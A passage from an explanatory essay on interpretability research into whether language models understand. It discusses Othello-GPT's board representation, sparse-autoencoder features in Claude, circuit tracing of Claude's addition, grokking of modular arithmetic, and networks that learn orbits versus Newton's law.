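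A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. Then

color = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can only add weighted numbers together, so it can't multiply m by t. The information had been there, but researchers had looked for it in the wrong form. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks something.

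Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner in Othello-GPT's board representation by adding the right directions, which reduced average errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also found signs of a cruder method. From about halfway through a game, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the full board did. Most empty squares tend to be legal moves late in a game, so a rough rule may be enough. But changing the board representation still changed the predicted moves then, so Othello-GPT seems to have used both methods.

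Beckmann and Queloz discuss later work by Lin and colleagues, who found many narrow rules in Othello-GPT. One rule updates particular squares only when someone plays A4 and certain neighboring squares are occupied. The network may therefore track the board through many special cases rather than a single general rule for flipping discs. Models with other designs also form similar representations of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that all of them learned the layout of the board.

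Othello-GPT is strong evidence that predicting sequences can teach a network more than which items tend to follow which. It has a world model, an internal representation of a situation that it keeps up to date and uses. But a game of Othello has at most 60 moves, and the list of moves determines everything about the board, while ordinary text leaves out much of the situation it describes. The result also doesn't show that the representation is connected to real boards, since mirror-image boards would produce exactly the same move lists.

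### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Finding a feature in a large language model is harder, partly because nobody knows in advance what to look for. Models also seem to represent many more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron takes part in representing many unrelated things. Researchers at Anthropic dealt with this by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a small number of parts:

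x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. The training penalizes activity, so nearly all the f's are zero for any token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active at once.

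One feature was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. On average, it was the most active feature for the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. So the feature responded to the same subject across different words and scripts.

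The researchers then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can make Claude talk about the bridge, but it shows less about what the feature does at normal levels, because the model never normally operates near that level.

Templeton and colleagues ran more informative tests on a feature for errors in computer code. It became active when the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not when the same misspelling appeared in walking directions. It was also active when a program divided by zero. The researchers point out that these tests show only that the feature responds to errors. When they forced it to be highly active, Claude made up an error message for a correct program. When they forced it strongly in the opposite direction and gave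 Claude a faulty program, Claude gave the result the program would have produced without the fault.

Another feature responded to functions that add. It was active on the name of a function that did no adding itself but called another function that did, so the feature depended on more than a plus sign. The researchers then artificially activated it while Claude predicted the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

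These examples are good evidence that Claude has internal features that behave somewhat like concepts and affect its answers. They don't show how much of its activity consists of such features. The researchers chose examples with clear interpretations, and used another Claude model to rate how well the interpretations fitted. About 65 percent of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Beckmann and Queloz also cite a study in which sparse autoencoders seemed to find interpretable features in untrained networks. A persuasive label is therefore not enough evidence on its own, and the interventions are much more important.

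### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers when it has to answer at once. For 36 + 59, they found two main paths that operated in parallel:

| Path | What it combined | What it produced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rough size | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | A sum near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | A sum ending in 5 |

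The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. The rough path doesn't have to be very accurate, because any estimate less than five away from the true sum gives the right answer when combined with the last digit.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but not the one the researchers had found. They checked that the same features were active in this longer conversation, so Claude hadn't switched to the school method. Lindsey and colleagues explain that Claude learned to describe addition from people's descriptions in its training text, and learned to do addition by a separate process.

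Claude's account was partly true, since both methods use a memorized table of single-digit sums. But the carrying seems to have been a plausible invention, like the reasons Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave for choosing stockings. A model's explanation after the fact is therefore weak evidence about its inner organization. The written steps of a reasoning model differ from such explanations because they come before the answer and can affect it.

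Several studies that Beckmann and Queloz discuss, including one by Nikankin and colleagues, describe arithmetic in language models as a collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb. One part of the network may register whether the sum is even, another its last digit, and others the range it falls in. No single part adds the numbers, and the model gives the answer that fits most of these clues. A skeptic can reasonably say that such a system gets sums right without having learned what addition is.

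The skeptic's view seems too harsh for two-digit sums. There are 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and a table of last digits needs only 100 entries, so Claude's method uses a good deal of the problem's structure. The school method also combines a memorized table with a few rules. The skeptic has a stronger case with long numbers. To add two ten-digit numbers the way Claude added 36 and 59, a model would need an estimate accurate to about one part in a billion. The school method is more general than Claude's two paths because it works for numbers of any length. A model that writes out its steps could use the school method, even if it adds short numbers by estimating.

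Claude also used part of its mechanism for addition in text that didn't ask for a sum, which suggests that the mechanism is more than a trick for passing arithmetic tests. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active just before the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998.

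Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz treat their three levels of internal organization as three kinds of understanding, each building on the one before. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is an example of conceptual understanding. State-of-the-world understanding covers facts fixed in training, such as where the bridge is, and facts that change as the model works, such as who holds a square in Othello. Principled understanding requires a general procedure instead of memorized cases.

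Their main example of principled understanding is a tiny network that Neel Nanda and other researchers trained to add numbers as people add hours on a clock, but with 113 numbers on the dial. Once a sum reaches 113, it starts again from 0, so 55 + 71 gives 13 rather than 126. The researchers gave the network some of the possible sums with their answers, but didn't explain the rule.

The model first memorized its training examples, soon getting nearly all of them right while doing badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Someone discovered this delayed jump after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation. Researchers call it "grokking", after a word for deep understanding in a novel by Robert Heinlein.

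The researchers examined the weights and found that the network had learned to turn each number into an angle. It combined the angles using formulas from trigonometry, such as

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

It then gave each possible answer c a score that was roughly

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

Each k stands for a circle on which the numbers go round k times as fast. The right answer scores 1, the maximum, on every circle. On the slowest circle, where k is 1, the answer next to the right one scores 0.998. On a circle with k = 20, it scores only 0.44, but some wrong answers further away score well. The network used about five circles, and only the right answer scored highly on all of them.

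The researchers also switched off parts of the network at different stages of training. The general procedure had formed gradually while the network still relied on memorized answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped later, as training removed the memorized answers. The jump occurred only when training penalized large weights, which favors compact solutions. So a network can contain a general procedure for some time before tests of its behavior reveal it.

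This is a very clear case of a network replacing memorized examples with a principle, but it is also a very small one. The network only learned to add numbers around one circle, and it saw the same examples thousands of times, far more often than large models see most of their training text. The result proves that training can produce a principle, but not that a language model has found one for any particular subject.

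### Good mechanisms next to crude ones

Beckmann and Queloz describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from stored passages that resemble entries in Block's lookup table to general procedures, and they don't conclude that models usually understand what they write about. Many of these mechanisms are active at once. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, for example, Claude used at least two paths. One started from words such as "plays" and favored sports in general, and the other from Jordan's name and favored basketball.

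Work by Merullo and colleagues suggests that researchers can partly separate the good mechanisms from the crude ones. They removed weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The models largely lost the ability to recite passages word for word and to answer factual questions from memory, but mostly kept the ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text they were given.

A less reliable mechanism in a model can override a better one. Beckmann and Queloz describe experiments in which researchers found a circuit that correctly followed the form of a logical argument. Other mechanisms responded to whether the statements were believable, and could outweigh the circuit. As a result, a model was less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises (all apples are vegetations, and all vegetations are institutions) than one of the same form about edible fruits.

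Competition like this might also explain why many models failed when "+" meant subtraction but did well when a strange letter meant addition. A model could have a mechanism for following the written rule but a stronger tendency to add whenever "+" appears. Nobody has traced those failures, but the explanation fits the pattern of scores.

Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from models because people can override their rules of thumb and look for a few principles that explain many facts, and they see this as an important reason to trust people's understanding. That describes good scientists better than most people most of the time. Students also judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and many physics students pass their exams by picking equations. Still, a person who notices two conflicting answers will often stop and try to resolve them, while the mechanisms found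 in models so far seem to have little central control.

Finding a good mechanism in a model doesn't guarantee that the model will use it next time. Claude's path from Dallas to Austin through Texas is evidence of how it answers the question tested and similar ones, but it doesn't show that Claude answers all geography questions this way.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Another group of researchers tested whether a network that predicts something accurately has also learned why it happens. Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of planets from the fact that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity:

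F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two objects from their masses and the distance between them. It applies to falling apples and tides as well as orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It became good at predicting their paths, even in solar systems it had not encountered. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, expecting this to be easy if it already relied on something like Newton's law.

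The network predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers looked for the formula that best fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that differed between sets of solar systems. The network seems to have learned separate tricks that worked for predicting paths but not for anything else.

Vafa and colleagues also proposed a general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. It gives a network many small sets of new examples and checks how the network extends each set to other cases, whereas the probes described earlier read the network's activations. If two lists of Othello moves lead to the same board, a network that relies on boards should give the same answer for both lists, whatever new question about boards it learns to answer. It should also usually treat different boards differently.

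Networks trained on Othello did badly on this test. They tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves alike, even when the discs were in different places. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which showed that Othello-GPT used a board representation to choose legal moves. But a world model that serves only one task is a weaker form of understanding than the term suggests. A person who understood the game could also use the board to answer a new question, such as who has more discs.

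*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply to Vafa's team, shows that the failure with orbits depended partly on the design of the team's network. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and it started with no information that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. It learned only a rough map of the tokens' positions. On that map, a circular orbit was a fuzzy cloud of points, which was too imprecise for calculating a force that depends on distance.

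Liu and colleagues therefore supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small errors to the positions during training, so that the network would learn to cope with its own mistakes. Networks with these changes learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get from Kepler to Newton, the researchers had to restrict the network to the last few positions. For short time steps, Newton's laws imply that

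next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given a long record of an orbit can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, but one given only two positions has to calculate the acceleration, which depends on the force. Networks given a short record developed internal representations of the forces.

This is good evidence that learning to predict can lead a network to a deeper law. It also supports Vafa and colleagues' warning, because a network may not find the law when an easier method predicts just as well. Liu and colleagues chose the restriction because they already knew that Newton's laws depend only on the recent past. A scientist with unexplained measurements wouldn't know which restriction to impose.

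The networks that predicted orbits in both studies were small and were trained only on orbits, so neither study shows how a current language model represents gravity. A chatbot can state Newton's law because it was trained on physics textbooks, but it is harder to tell whether it uses the law when it solves a problem. The detailed studies of Claude have a similar limit, since they examined models from 2024 as they worked out short answers. A model searching for a proof may write many thousands of tokens, run programs and correct itself, and a map of how it chose one token would explain very little of that process.

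### Does the mechanism have to be human-like?

Some findings in models resemble findings in the human brain. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings of neurons in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Like the Golden Gate Bridge feature, it responded to one subject in very different forms. But the recordings were closer to a probe than to an intervention, since they didn't show what the neuron contributed to the patient's thoughts.

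People also seem to have partly separate systems for exact and approximate arithmetic. In 1999, Stanislas Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues taught people who spoke both Russian and English new sums in one of the two languages. People were slower at exact sums when tested in the other language, but not at estimating. Brain scans linked exact sums with areas involved in language and estimates with areas in the parietal lobes. Dehaene and Laurent Cohen had earlier described a man with brain damage who could no longer do simple sums but could still reject answers that were far too large.

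Human mental arithmetic only partly resembles Claude's two paths. When people add 36 and 59 in their heads, they usually work in steps, for example by adding 60 and taking away 1. They may use an estimate to check the answer, but they don't normally get the answer by combining an estimate with a last digit. Researchers also know the human method in less detail than Claude's, because they can't trace a sum through a living brain neuron by neuron.

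A different method isn't a good reason to deny that a model understands. People's methods differ too, and a child who learned on an abacus may picture beads instead of written digits. Block made a similar point about his Martians. It matters more whether the method works for new cases and whether its answer would change if the facts did. The network that added on a circle used trigonometry, which hardly anyone would use to add, but its method worked for every sum it could receive.

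A general method isn't enough for understanding either. A pocket calculator has a more reliable method for addition than any person, but few people would say it understands addition, partly because someone else has to recognize that a problem calls for adding and choose the numbers. If understanding is partly a matter of seeing connections, a model should also be able to recognize when a method applies. By that standard, Claude's use of addition to date a volume of *Polymer* is better evidence of understanding than its answer to 36 + 59.
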